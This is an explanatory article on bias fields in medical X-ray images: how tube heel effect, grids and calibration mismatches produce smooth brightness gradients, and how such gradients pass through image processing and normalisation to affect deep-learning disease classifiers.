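# Bias fields in medical X-ray images and the reliability of deep-learning classifiers

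## X-ray classifiers, distribution shift and the meaning of "bias field"

A bias field is a smooth change in brightness across a medical image, caused by the equipment rather than the patient. For example, one side of a chest X-ray may come out a few per cent brighter than the other, although the two lungs are equally healthy. A radiologist may well not notice the difference. But hospitals also run deep-learning classifiers on X-ray images. These programs compute a score for pneumonia, tuberculosis or some other finding directly from the pixel values, which a bias field changes.

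### From beam to image

In projection radiography, the ordinary flat X-ray, a tube sends a beam through the body onto a detector. Tissue absorbs part of the beam, and the detector records the rest. Bone absorbs a lot and appears white, while the lungs, which are mostly air, absorb little and appear black. For a chest image, the patient normally stands and the beam enters through the back. Patients too ill to stand often lie in bed, and the beam enters through the front.

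For a single ray, and leaving scattered radiation aside, the physics fits in one line. Let $I_0$ be the intensity that the tube sends towards the pixel at position $(x,y)$, and let $\mu$ be the strength of absorption at each point along the path. The detector then receives

$$I(x,y) = I_0(x,y)\, e^{-\int \mu \, ds}$$

So each pixel adds up the attenuation from everything the ray has crossed, such as skin, muscle, lung, and ribs on both sides of the lung. If $I_0$ is uneven across the detector, the unevenness multiplies the signal, whatever the anatomy. Software then sets the brightness and contrast and makes the dense parts white, so the image on the screen differs from the raw signal.

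### From image to disease score

Most X-ray classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers, and both start from a shrunken image. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) compared eight such models in *From Adults to Children*, resizing every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. The grids in the first layers respond to edges and light or dark spots, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others, an operation called attention. Even in the first layer, the top of one lung can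 therefore influence the numbers for the bottom of the other.

In both designs, most of the network (the encoder) converts the image into a long list of numbers that summarises it, and a small final layer (the classification head) converts the list into a score between 0 and 1 for each disease. Training adjusts the weights, about 7 million in the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and about 86 million in a standard vision transformer, until the scores agree with the radiologists' labels for the training images. Those labels record which diseases are present, but not which differences in brightness come from the chest and which from the X-ray tube.

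### Accuracy and AUROC

The user needs a threshold to turn a score into a yes or no. *G4 & the balanced metric family* (2024), a paper on validating medical devices, gives 0.5 as a common choice. Accuracy is the share of images for which that answer is correct, and it is easy to misread when a disease is rare. One test set in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) held 9,244 chest X-rays, of which 300 showed pneumonia. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 96.8% accurate on that set.

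Researchers therefore usually report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of diseased patients that the classifier flags against the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random diseased person scores higher than a random healthy one (*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, 2024). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

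Suppose three patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient scores higher in eleven (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets five of the seven patients right.

Suppose some change in the images halves every score. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But no score reaches 0.5 any more, so the classifier misses all three cases of pneumonia. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes that AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their values. A study of brightness changes that reports only AUROC can therefore miss a failure that a clinic would notice within days. Reporting only accuracy would reveal the failure,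 but not whether the network can no longer detect the disease or just needs a different threshold.

AUROC can also be misleading when a disease is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on such measures, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32. Average precision, which some of the studies on X-ray scanners use, depends on the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

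### Distribution shift

Each of these numbers describes a classifier's performance on one collection of images. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) defines the quantity a hospital cares about as the average error over the images the model will be used on, and points out that a test estimates this error only if the test images reasonably represent those images. Distribution shift occurs when they do not, meaning that the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of the image $X$ and the diagnosis $Y$ in training differs from the one in use.

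A special case matters most here. In covariate shift, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it, the images change but the relation between image and diagnosis does not:

$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_s(Y|X) = P_t(Y|X)$$

where $s$ is the source of the training data and $t$ the target, the place of use. The same survey names differences in scanners and acquisition protocols among the usual causes. A mild bias field comes close to this definition: it alters the pixels, and the patient has whatever disease they had before. A severe one need not, since shading strong enough to bury a faint shadow in the lung takes away evidence that even a perfect reader would need.

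X-ray classifiers are often sensitive to distribution shift in general. In tests by Inácio and colleagues, the best models reached an AUROC of about 92% on adults, the group they were trained on, and about 78% on children. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to age, because the children's images came from a different dataset and so also differed in acquisition.

Stammel and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the equipment. They trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one scanner manufacturer and tested them on images from another, keeping the mix of ages and the share of pneumonia the same. Performance fell substantially when classifiers moved from scanners labelled IDC to Philips scanners, but improved when they moved the other way, so a shift in the data does not necessarily make a classifier worse.

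In the same experiment, the team also applied standard brightness, contrast and gamma changes to the original test images, but performance consistently dropped less than it did on real images from Philips scanners. Robustness to these changes is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a new scanner. This doesn't show that bias fields explain the difference, because two makes of scanner differ in many ways at once. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists image preprocessing and hospital protocols as sources of shift alongside the hardware.

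### The bias field as a multiplication

The standard model of a bias field is a product. In the notation of Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*,

$$X^a = X \cdot B$$

where $X$ is the clean image, $B$ is the field and $X^a$ is the image that the classifier receives. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where $B$ is 1 nothing changes. If $B$ rises gradually from 0.9 at the left edge to 1.1 at the right, then tissue with a true value of 100 has the value 90 on the left and 110 on the right. This visible result, one tissue with different values in different places, goes by the name of intensity inhomogeneity.

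Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log X^a = \log X + \log B$$

At the left edge of the example, with natural logarithms, 4.500 = 4.605 − 0.105. Taking logarithms is useful because the field can then be subtracted. It probably also explains the name. A lecture slide from the MIT AI Lab on a 1994 method by Wells uses "gain field" for the factor that multiplies the signal and "bias field" for the quantity that the method estimates after the logarithm. A bias in this sense is an offset, as in a weighing scale that always reads a little high. It has nothing to do with unfairness, although "bias" in the literature on medical AI more often refers to patient groups that the training data under-represent.

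The formula alone excludes very little, because for any two images without black pixels, some $B$ turns one into the other. $B$ is a bias field only if it varies slowly across the image, and this smoothness also gives a chance of recovering it afterwards. Kubecka, Jan and Kolar (2010), in *Retrospective Illumination Correction of Retinal Images*, describe separating the field from the image as a problem with more unknowns than observations, since two numbers must be recovered from the one value measured at each pixel.

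Smoothness separates a bias field from noise. Noise jumps from one pixel to the next, and averaging a pixel with its neighbours removes much of it. The same averaging leaves a bias field almost untouched, because the neighbours share it. Real images contain both, and the most common model, according to Song, Zheng and He (2017), in *A Review of Methods for Bias Correction in Medical Images*, adds the noise after the multiplication:

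$$S(x,y) = I(x,y)\,B(x,y) + \eta(x,y)$$

Here $S$ is the recorded image, $I$ is the clean image and $\eta$ is the noise. An alternative model also multiplies the noise by the field, on the assumption that the noise arises in the tissue and not in the scanner. Most correction methods ignore the noise term.

A bias field also differs from a global intensity change, though this difference is subtler and easier to overlook when reading experiments. Increasing the brightness, stretching the contrast or applying a gamma curve (raising every pixel value to a fixed power) applies the same rule to every pixel, so two pixels that were equal before are equal after. A bias field can make equal pixels unequal. It can even reverse which of two pixels is brighter, which no brightness or gamma setting does. In the example above, a spot with a true value of 105 at the left edge falls to 94.5 while a spot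 of 100 at the right edge rises to 110, so the originally brighter spot is now the darker one.

Simple preprocessing that subtracts each image's mean and divides by its standard deviation cancels a constant factor exactly, but not one that varies across the image.

### A term from MRI

The term "bias field" and most methods for removing bias fields come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where the cause is different. Despotović, Goossens and Philips (2015), in *MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain*, trace the bias field to unevenness in the magnetic field, the varying sensitivity of the receiving coil, and the interaction between the magnetic field and the patient's body. The bias field grows with the strength of the magnet. It is almost invisible at 0.5 tesla but strong enough to disturb automatic analysis at 1.5 tesla and above.

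The term then spread from MRI to other kinds of imaging. Kubecka and colleagues say that they borrow it from MRI for photographs of the retina. Song and colleagues list X-rays among the kinds of image affected by bias fields, as do Pang, Guan and colleagues (2023) in *Image segmentation based on the hybrid bias field correction*. *Detection of COVID-19 in X-ray Images* (2022) includes "bias field correction" as a preparatory step for chest X-rays. When Tian and colleagues introduce the idea for X-ray classifiers, they mostly cite work on MRI.

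An X-ray machine has no receiving coil or magnet, so none of the MRI causes of bias fields apply, but it has its own, such as the heel effect, a weakening of the beam towards one side of the tube. The product model still fits the raw signal quite well, because an uneven beam intensity $I_0$ multiplies what the detector records. It is more of an approximation for the finished image, because software commonly takes a logarithm before display, which turns the effect of the uneven beam into an added term.

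Another assumption from MRI is less valid for X-rays. Many correction methods rely on each tissue having the same brightness throughout the image, which is roughly true of a thin slice through a brain. In a chest X-ray, each pixel combines all the tissues in the beam's path, so a gradual change in brightness from the middle of the chest to its edge may be shading from the tube or may reflect the shape of the patient.

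The claim that people barely notice bias fields also comes from MRI research. Despotović and colleagues report that trained experts can read MRI scans with an inhomogeneity of 10 to 30%, while automatic segmentation, the division of the image into tissues, performs much worse. The segmentation methods they had in mind mostly predate deep learning and explicitly assumed even brightness. The evidence for X-rays is weaker. Tian and colleagues, who computed bias fields to make classifiers fail, judged most of their altered images indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not show the images to radiologists.

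One harmful bias field is enough to show that a brightness change a human reader barely notices can alter a network's diagnosis, and an attacker can use a computer to search through thousands of fields for one. Estimating how often this happens in practice requires evidence about the fields that real X-ray tubes and detectors produce, which nobody selects for the harm they do.

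## How X-ray equipment produces uneven brightness, and what calibration leaves behind

The largest smooth field in a raw X-ray image usually comes from the tube, where a high voltage drives electrons from the cathode into the anode, a metal disc with a sloping face. The electrons travel a short way into the metal before they produce X-rays, so the X-rays must pass through some of the anode to get out. Rays heading for the anode side of the detector leave at a shallower angle to the anode's surface and pass through more metal than rays heading for the cathode side. The anode side of the detector therefore receives less radiation, which is known as the heel effect.

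### The size of the heel effect

Behiels, Maes and colleagues (2001), in *Retrospective Correction of the Heel Effect in Hand Radiographs*, derive the effect from the shape of the tube. They treat all the X-rays as coming from one point inside the anode, at an average depth $D_{ave}$ along the path of the incoming electrons. The anode's face makes an angle $\theta$ with the central ray, which runs straight to the middle of the detector. The shortest distance from the point to the face is then $D_{ave}\cos\theta$. A ray that leaves at an angle $\phi$ to the central ray, counted as positive towards the cathode, meets the face at the angle $\phi+\theta$. Its path through the metal is therefore

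$$r = \frac{D_{ave}\cos\theta}{\sin(\phi+\theta)}$$

and the intensity that emerges is

$$I = I_0\, e^{-\mu r}$$

Here $I_0$ is the intensity at the point of origin, and $\mu$ is how strongly the anode metal absorbs X-rays. The tangent of the ray's angle, $\tan\phi$, is the distance from the centre of the detector to where the ray lands, divided by the distance from the X-ray source to the detector (the source-to-image distance, or SID).

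Suppose $\theta$ is 15° and the edges of the detector lie 20 cm from its centre. Let $\mu D_{ave}$ be 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration. The formula then gives these results:

| SID | Quantity | Anode edge | Centre | Cathode edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | Path through the metal | 15.0 × $D_{ave}$ | 3.7 × $D_{ave}$ | 2.2 × $D_{ave}$ |
| 1 m | Share of $I_0$ that emerges | 47% | 83% | 90% |
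| 1.8 m | Path through the metal | 6.4 × $D_{ave}$ | 3.7 × $D_{ave}$ | 2.7 × $D_{ave}$ |
| 1.8 m | Share of $I_0$ that emerges | 73% | 83% | 88% |

When the detector is 1 m from the X-ray tube, its anode-side edge receives about 53% of the intensity that its cathode-side edge does. At 1.8 m, a common distance for standing chest X-rays, the figure is about 83%, because the same detector covers a narrower angle of the beam.

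The field is also lopsided. At 1 m, intensity rises by 8% from the centre to the cathode edge but falls by 43% from the centre to the anode edge. In the model, intensity reaches zero where the ray runs parallel to the anode's face. At 1 m, this point is 27 cm from the centre for a 15° anode and 21 cm for a 12° anode. Manufacturers still use small angles because they make the source look smaller from the detector, which gives a sharper image.

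Behiels and colleagues checked the model on an exposure with nothing in the beam. Intensity fell smoothly from cathode to anode and stayed almost constant in the perpendicular direction, although some of their hand X-rays were uneven in that direction too. For real tubes, *Patient radiation dosimetry for fluoroscopically guided interventions*, a review of radiation doses in X-ray-guided procedures, gives a difference of about 35% between the two ends of a large beam at a depth of 1 cm in water, so the size of the illustrative figures is realistic.

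The formula uses a single $\mu$, a simplification that becomes important during calibration. Metal absorbs low-energy X-rays more readily than high-energy ones, so the beam on the anode side is weaker and has a higher average energy, and the pattern changes with the tube voltage.

### Distance, scatter, grids and detectors

Radiation also spreads out as it travels, and its intensity falls with the square of the distance from the source. The edges of a flat detector are slightly farther from the tube than the centre is, so they receive less radiation, and the loss is the same on both sides. At an edge 20 cm off centre, the intensity is about 4% lower than at the centre when the tube is 1 m from the detector, and about 1% lower when it is 1.8 m away.

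Scatter is harder to fit into the product model because it adds to the signal instead of multiplying it. Some X-rays change direction inside the patient and land in the wrong place on the detector, where they form a smooth haze. If two neighbouring spots have values of 100 and 80, a bias field of 0.9 turns them into 90 and 72, and the second is still 80% of the first. A haze of 50 turns them into 150 and 130, which raises the second to 87% of the first and reduces the relative contrast between them.

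The haze also depends on the patient, so two people X-rayed on the same machine will have different hazes. *Acceptance Testing and Quality Control of Digital Radiographic Imaging Systems* (Gauntt, Ranger et al., 2024), the final report of an American Association of Physicists in Medicine task group (TG-150), describes how scatter increases with beam width. Scatter also rises more steeply with thickness under the middle of a test block than at the sides.

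To reduce scatter, radiographers often put a grid of thin lead strips in front of the detector. In a focused grid, the strips are angled to point towards the tube when it is centred and at the right distance. If the tube is at the wrong distance, the strips also block part of the direct beam, and the loss grows towards both sides. If it is also off centre, one side loses more than the other.

Gauntt and colleagues advise physicists to investigate when either side of a test image differs from the centre by more than 20%, so a grid that darkens or lightens one side by 15% would pass. The 20% threshold is roughly the loss from a common type of grid when the tube is an inch off centre.

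The detector also adds unevenness, since no two pixels respond equally to radiation. Much of this unevenness is not smooth. The Carestream detectors in *Evaluation of cassette‐based digital radiography detectors using standardized image quality metrics* (Li, Greene and colleagues, 2016) consist of 20 by 24 chips with 128 by 128 pixels each, so a difference between chips produces a block with sharp edges rather than a smooth bias field.

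### Flat-field correction

Manufacturers deal with most of this unevenness through flat-field correction. An engineer exposes the detector with no patient in the beam, usually through a uniform sheet of metal, and the system stores the result as a flat image $F$. The system also records a dark image $D$ without any X-rays, because the pixels produce a small signal even then. It corrects each raw image $R$ pixel by pixel:

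$$C = k\,\frac{R-D}{F-D}$$

The constant $k$, usually the average of $F-D$, keeps the corrected values $C$ in a convenient range. *Flat-field correction technique for digital detectors* (Seibert, Boone and Lindfors, 1998) expresses the same calculation as multiplication by a stored correction image.

To see what cancels, let $g$ be the sensitivity of a pixel and $T$ the share of the beam that passes through the patient. Let $B_{cal}$ be the unevenness of the beam during calibration and $B_{img}$ its unevenness when the radiographer takes the image. Leaving scatter aside, $F-D$ is proportional to $g\,B_{cal}$ and $R-D$ is proportional to $g\,B_{img}\,T$. Dividing one by the other gives

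$$C \propto T \cdot \frac{B_{img}}{B_{cal}}$$

Calibration completely cancels each pixel's sensitivity, but it cancels the unevenness of the beam only if that unevenness was the same during calibration and imaging. Gauntt and colleagues therefore expect calibration to remove the heel effect completely when the image is taken under the calibration conditions, including the same detector orientation.

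An image can stay very uneven after correction if it is taken at a different distance from the calibration. Suppose an engineer calibrates the detector at 1.8 m, where the anode edge gets 83% of the cathode edge's intensity. A radiographer then takes an image at 1 m, where the anode edge gets 53%. After correction, the anode edge has 53/83, or 64%, of the cathode edge's value. If the two distances were swapped, the correction would overshoot, and the anode edge would have 83/53, or 157%, of the cathode edge's value.

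Rotating the detector by 180° between the two exposures is just as harmful, even with both at 1.8 m, because the correction then boosts the edge that already receives more radiation. The weaker edge ends up at 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, of the stronger one.

In *Heel effect adaptive flat field correction of digital x-ray detectors*, Yu and Wang (2013) propose a way to correct for changes in the distance between the tube and the detector. When the tube moves farther away, each pixel's sensitivity stays the same but the heel pattern stretches. A ray that lands 10 cm from the centre at 1 m lands 18 cm from it at 1.8 m. Yu and Wang therefore calibrate at the shortest and longest distances in normal use, and an algorithm separates the detector's sensitivity from the heel pattern. The system can then calculate the pattern for any distance in between.

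In tests on flat images and body-like test objects, the method reduced correction errors by about 80% compared with conventional calibration at one distance, and by about 70% compared with interpolating between calibrations. These figures are relative, so they don't show how much unevenness remained in the images.

Other mismatches are harder to calculate. Engineers often calibrate at one tube voltage, while radiographers use several, and the heel effect changes with voltage. The flat image also lacks the patient's scatter, so dividing by it cannot remove the haze that scatter adds. Seibert and colleagues, who worked with a small detector for breast biopsies, warn that fixed patterns may not cancel fully when the exposure or scatter differs widely from calibration, and that significant changes in geometry can also give poor results. The correction can also become less effective over time,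 according to the *ACPSEM position paper* (Ireland, Perdomo and colleagues, 2024), a set of Australasian recommendations for testing X-ray equipment.

Some equipment doesn't correct the heel effect. Gauntt and colleagues give the example of storage phosphor systems, an older technology in which a scanner reads the image from a reusable plate after the exposure. Behiels and colleagues used such plates and considered calibration images impractical because the plate's position relative to the tube varied between images.

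### What physicists have measured

Li and colleagues tested what calibration leaves behind on eleven portable detectors, using a draft of the TG-150 tests. They divided the central 82.5% of each flat image into small squares and averaged the pixel values in each square. Global signal non-uniformity is the gap between the highest and lowest of these averages, as a percentage of the overall mean:

$$\text{non-uniformity} = \frac{\max(m_i)-\min(m_i)}{\text{mean}(m_i)} \times 100\%$$

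where $m_i$ is the average of square $i$.

For seven Carestream detectors, the result was between 0.3% and 0.7%. The team tested each one under ideal conditions, straight after calibration and without moving the detector or the tube. For four GE detectors in regular clinical use, it was between 1.2% and 5.7%. Two of these started between 3.6% and 5.7%, depending on where the team placed them, and fell to 1.2% after a new calibration. The full difference from edge to edge may have been somewhat larger, because the squares left out the borders of the image, where the heel effect is strongest.

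The positions of the detector and tube made a large difference. After recalibrating one Carestream detector, the team repeatedly moved it and the tube and put them back. The results were always worse than in the exact calibration position, and they varied at least as much as those from the seven different detectors.

The worst case involved the GE system, which stores three calibrations for each detector, one each for the wall stand, the table and the tabletop. It uses the tabletop calibration when a radiographer puts the detector anywhere else, such as under a patient on a trolley, and it cannot control which way round the detector lies. Li and colleagues found a gradient of 33% from one edge to the other when the detector was reversed. The worked example gave 31% for a reversed detector at 1.8 m, but the close match is luck, because $\mu D_{ave}$ was an arbitrary choice.

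A gradient of that size made radiologists complain about clinical images, so human readers do notice some bias fields in X-rays. The gradient was just above the 10 to 30% that Despotović and colleagues describe as tolerable for experts reading MRI scans.

There is no general limit on how uneven a detector's signal may be. Gauntt and colleagues recommend comparing each signal-uniformity result with the manufacturer's specification or with the result measured when the hospital accepted the detector. They also note that the link between such measurements and clinical image quality is not well established.

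Chou (2021), in *Evaluation of Non-Uniform Image Quality Caused by Anode Heel Effect*, addressed that question more directly by measuring how much information the heel effect removes from an image. Chou glued 14 acrylic discs together in order of size to make a test object that rises in circular steps from 2 mm thick at the rim to 28 mm at the centre. A digital X-ray system with a flat-panel detector imaged the object ten times at each setting, from 100 cm away.

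Chou then sampled pixels from every step along a line from the centre to the rim and repeated this in 36 directions. For each direction, Chou calculated the normalised mutual information, a score from 0 to 100% that reflects how reliably the pixel values identify the step they came from. If the object is symmetrical and the beam is even, the score should be the same in every direction.

The score changed significantly with direction, and it improved significantly on the anode side after Chou fitted a smooth curve to the background and subtracted it. A conventional test object with 144 small discs showed no such difference. Chou suspects this is because its discs sit mostly in the centre of the image, where the field changes little. A test that counts visible details can therefore miss a bias field that changes the pixel values a classifier uses.

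The study is a limited guide to chest X-rays because Chou used 40 to 60 kilovolts and at most 28 mm of plastic, whereas Gauntt and colleagues suggest 80 to 140 kilovolts for testing equipment that takes only chest images. The score also cannot be converted into a percentage difference in brightness.

A follow-up study, *Comparison of Non-Uniform Image Quality Caused by Anode Heel Effect* (Chang and Chou, 2022), compared two systems with anode angles of 16° and 12°. Engineers had calibrated both detectors at 180 cm, but the images were taken at 100 cm, the same mismatch as in the worked example. With the same illustrative value of $\mu D_{ave}$, the formula predicts that the anode edge of the 30 cm test object will have about 87% of the cathode edge's value for the 16° anode and 64% for the 12° anode. Image quality was indeed less uniform with the 12° anode, but the two systems also had different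 detectors, so the angle may not be the only reason.

### From multiplication to addition

Up to this stage, an uneven beam multiplies the pixel values. That changes when the system takes a logarithm, as many systems do. Gauntt and colleagues give this typical conversion from the dose at the detector, $d$, to a pixel value between 0 and 4,095:

$$\text{pixel value} = 1024\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{d}{d_0}\right) + 2048$$

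where $d_0$ is a reference dose of 10 micrograys.

If the residual field reduces the dose at one edge to 64% of its correct value, a pixel behind the lung might fall from 1,000 to 640 before the logarithm, and a pixel behind the heart from 100 to 64, losses of 360 and 36. After the logarithm, both fall by about 198, because $1024\,\log_{10}0.64 \approx -198$. The difference between a small nodule and the lung around it also stays the same wherever the nodule lies in the field.

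The software that produces the finished image usually shows areas that received less radiation as whiter, so the anode side looks whiter, as if the tissue there were denser.

The software also applies a tone curve, which raises the contrast in some ranges of brightness and lowers it in others. If $L$ is the logarithmic pixel value, $b$ the shift from the field and $t$ the tone curve, the finished value is approximately

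$$t(L+b) \approx t(L) + t'(L)\,b$$

where $t'(L)$ is the slope of the curve at $L$. Where the curve is steep, the field has a large effect. Where the curve is nearly flat, in the darkest and lightest areas, the field almost disappears. By now it neither multiplies the image by a smooth field nor adds one to it, since its effect at each point depends on the tissue there.

| Stage | What the system has done | Effect of an uneven beam |
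|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Recorded the detector signal | Multiplies the direct signal by $B_{img}$ |
| Corrected data, linear | Applied flat-field correction | Multiplies it by the residual $B_{img}/B_{cal}$ |
| Corrected data, logarithmic | Taken the logarithm | Adds a smooth field |
| Finished image | Applied a tone curve and filters | Shifts each pixel by an amount that depends on its brightness |
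| 8-bit export | Rounded to 256 levels and clipped the extremes | As above, but lost in clipped areas |

Tian and colleagues multiply finished images by a factor. A factor of 0.9 lowers a pixel value of 200 by 20, but a value of 50 by only 5. In a logarithmic image without a tone curve, an uneven beam would change both values by the same amount.

Some systems also apply filters that compress the dynamic range, usually by weakening gradual changes in brightness so that the lungs and the spine are both easy to see. A bias field is also a gradual change, so this step probably weakens it, along with some of the real differences between parts of the chest. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because manufacturers often keep the details secret. Hospitals can also adjust the processing to suit their radiologists, so two hospitals with identical tubes may store different versions of the same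 field.

Brightness and contrast in digital X-rays often depend entirely on this processing, according to *An exposure indicator for digital radiography*, an earlier AAPM report. Gauntt and colleagues found that many X-ray workstations cannot send unprocessed data directly to the hospital's image archive, so datasets drawn from these archives will normally contain processed images.

### Export to 8 bits

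Public datasets often store X-rays as 8-bit image files, which have only 256 levels of grey. The exporter chooses a range of pixel values, called the window, and spreads it over those levels. Gauntt and colleagues recommend a 16-fold range of dose for inspecting test images on a logarithmic scale. In their typical conversion, a window that wide spans about 1,230 pixel values, so each level of grey covers nearly five of them.

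If we ignore tone curves and filters, the 0.7% non-uniformity of the worst Carestream detector would then be less than one grey level, so rounding would mostly hide it. The 5.7% of the worst GE detector would be about five levels, and the reversed detector's 33% would be about 37 levels, or roughly a seventh of the scale from black to white.

Clipping causes a more permanent loss, which no later correction can undo. Everything outside the window becomes pure black or pure white, erasing both the field and the anatomy there. A strong field can also push otherwise visible tissue out of the window.

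### The residual field in clinical images

These measurements give a plausible range for today's clinical images, but not an average. They come from flat images and test objects, and Li and colleagues tested only two makes of detector. A residual field of a few per cent or less seems likely when a recently calibrated detector sits in a fixed stand at its calibration distance. The field can reach a third when a portable detector is the wrong way round.

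Li and colleagues did not count how often radiographers place detectors that way, so their results cannot show how common strong fields are. The risk is probably highest at the bedside, where nothing fixes the distance or orientation. Patients X-rayed at the bedside tend to be sicker than those who can stand at a wall unit, so strong fields may be more common in images of seriously ill people.

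## How a smooth brightness change alters a network's output

A bias field can change a classifier's score in two ways. It can directly alter the numbers the network computes from a chest X-ray, so that a healthy lung looks more like a diseased one or the reverse. It can also affect what the network learns during training. If unevenly bright images come mostly from sick patients, the network may learn to use the unevenness as a sign of disease. Arithmetic explains most of the direct effect, but experiments are needed to measure how much either effect matters in a trained network.

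### What normalisation removes

Software often standardises an image before the network receives it. In z-score normalisation, it subtracts the mean pixel value $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If a machine multiplies every pixel value $x$ by the same positive gain $g$, the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, and the gain cancels:

$$\frac{gx-g\mu}{g\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

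This works only if the software calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each image. Many pipelines use fixed values from the training set, so even a constant gain changes the network's input.

A bias field multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by its own gain $B_i$. Normalisation uses a single mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ for the whole image, so the normalised value, $(B_i x_i - m)/s$, still depends on $B_i$.

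Suppose the first ten pixels in a row of eleven show healthy lung with a true value of 100, and the last shows an opacity (a whiter patch, as in pneumonia) with a true value of 120. A bias field falls steadily from 1.1 at the first pixel to 0.9 at the last.

| | Healthy lung, first pixel | Healthy lung, tenth pixel | Opacity, last pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Z-score without the field | −0.32 | −0.32 | 3.16 |
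| Value with the field | 110 | 92 | 108 |
| Z-score with the field | 1.43 | −1.65 | 1.09 |

The bias field makes healthy lung at the bright end of the image brighter than the opacity, which would stand out clearly without the field. Normalisation does not change that order.

However, the opacity is still 16 above the healthy pixel beside it, down from 20. A network that compares neighbouring pixels is therefore affected much less than one that compares distant parts of the image.

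### Through the layers of a network

Let $w_k$ be the weights of one filter, one of the small grids in the first layer of a convolutional network. The field hardly changes across the few pixels under the grid, so it has nearly the same value $B$ at all of them:

$$\sum_k w_k B_k x_k \approx B \sum_k w_k x_k$$

In a filter that detects edges, the positive and negative weights usually add up to about zero, so its output over flat tissue is close to zero whatever the value of $B$. At the border of an opacity, a field of 0.9 weakens the filter's response by 10%. If the X-ray system has already taken a logarithm, the field instead adds a nearly constant amount to the pixels under the filter, and the weights cancel it. A filter with only positive weights measures average brightness, so its output shows the field's full effect.

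Edge filters respond slightly to the slope of a field. A field that falls steadily from 1.1 to 0.9 across an image 224 pixels wide changes by less than 0.001 per pixel. A filter that subtracts each pixel's right neighbor from its left neighbor gives about 0.18 everywhere on healthy lung with a value of 100, but 20 at a sharp border where an opacity with a value of 120 ends.

The bias field produces much smaller responses than the border of the opacity, but its effect can add up because later layers combine responses from wide areas. Many networks set negative responses to zero and eventually average the results. Along one row, the field's 222 responses of 0.18 add up to about 40. One border of the opacity produces a response of 20 at two adjacent positions, which also adds up to 40, while the opposite border produces negative responses, which become zero. A network can avoid confusing the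 field with the opacity by discarding small responses, but only if training has set its thresholds to do so.

Most networks also contain normalisation layers. These act on the filter responses, and they differ in where they get their averages:

| Layer | Source of the averages when the network is in use | A constant gain | A bias field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Stored values from training | Remains | Remains |
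| Instance normalisation | One filter's responses across the whole image | Cancels, if the responses scale with the gain | Remains |
| Layer normalisation in a vision transformer | The list of numbers for one patch | Partly cancels | Partly cancels |

Batch normalisation, which DenseNet-121 uses, corrects brightness changes the least, because after training it applies the same fixed subtraction and division to every image. Instance normalisation, like the z-score, uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole image, so it cannot remove a brightness change that varies across the image.

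Layer normalisation is more promising because it treats each patch separately. Across a patch of 16 pixels, the field in the example changes by only about 0.014, so it acts almost like a constant gain. But a standard vision transformer adds constants that do not scale with the gain, including a code for the patch's position, before the first of these layers. A parallel path also carries the unnormalised numbers to later layers. If the field adds to the pixel values instead of multiplying them, layer normalisation does not generally remove it.

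So these standard designs do not guarantee that a bias field will have no effect on the score. The size of the effect depends on the trained weights, particularly on how much the network uses slow changes in brightness across the image.

### How much networks rely on slow changes

Researchers study this by splitting images into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad waves that rise and fall only a few times across the image, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as edges and grain.

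A field that adds to a logarithmic image lies almost entirely in the lowest frequencies. A field that multiplies the image also mixes each frequency slightly with its neighbours. Filtering experiments therefore measure how much a network uses the frequencies where most of the field lies, which is related to, but not the same as, the effect of a bias field.

Chest X-rays contain low-frequency information that networks can use. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally consider impossible from an X-ray. When they kept only low frequencies, performance held up until the filter left a disc about ten units across in the frequency plane, by which point the images were badly blurred. The networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. An image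 that small contains little except the broad distribution of brightness, which is what a bias field changes.

However, networks given only high frequencies also predicted race well, so the information was spread over the whole spectrum. And predicting race is a different task from detecting disease.

Gradual brightness changes across an image may not matter much for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained disease classifiers on chest X-rays after contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), which adjusts contrast separately in small tiles and so tends to reduce brightness differences between distant regions. The diagnostic AUROC was 0.765 with CLAHE and 0.764 without it on images from the training source, and 0.738 and 0.742 respectively on images from another hospital. Reducing those brightness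 differences apparently removed little diagnostic information. But each network was tested on images preprocessed in the same way as its training images, so the result doesn't show how a network trained on ordinary images would react to a new bias field.

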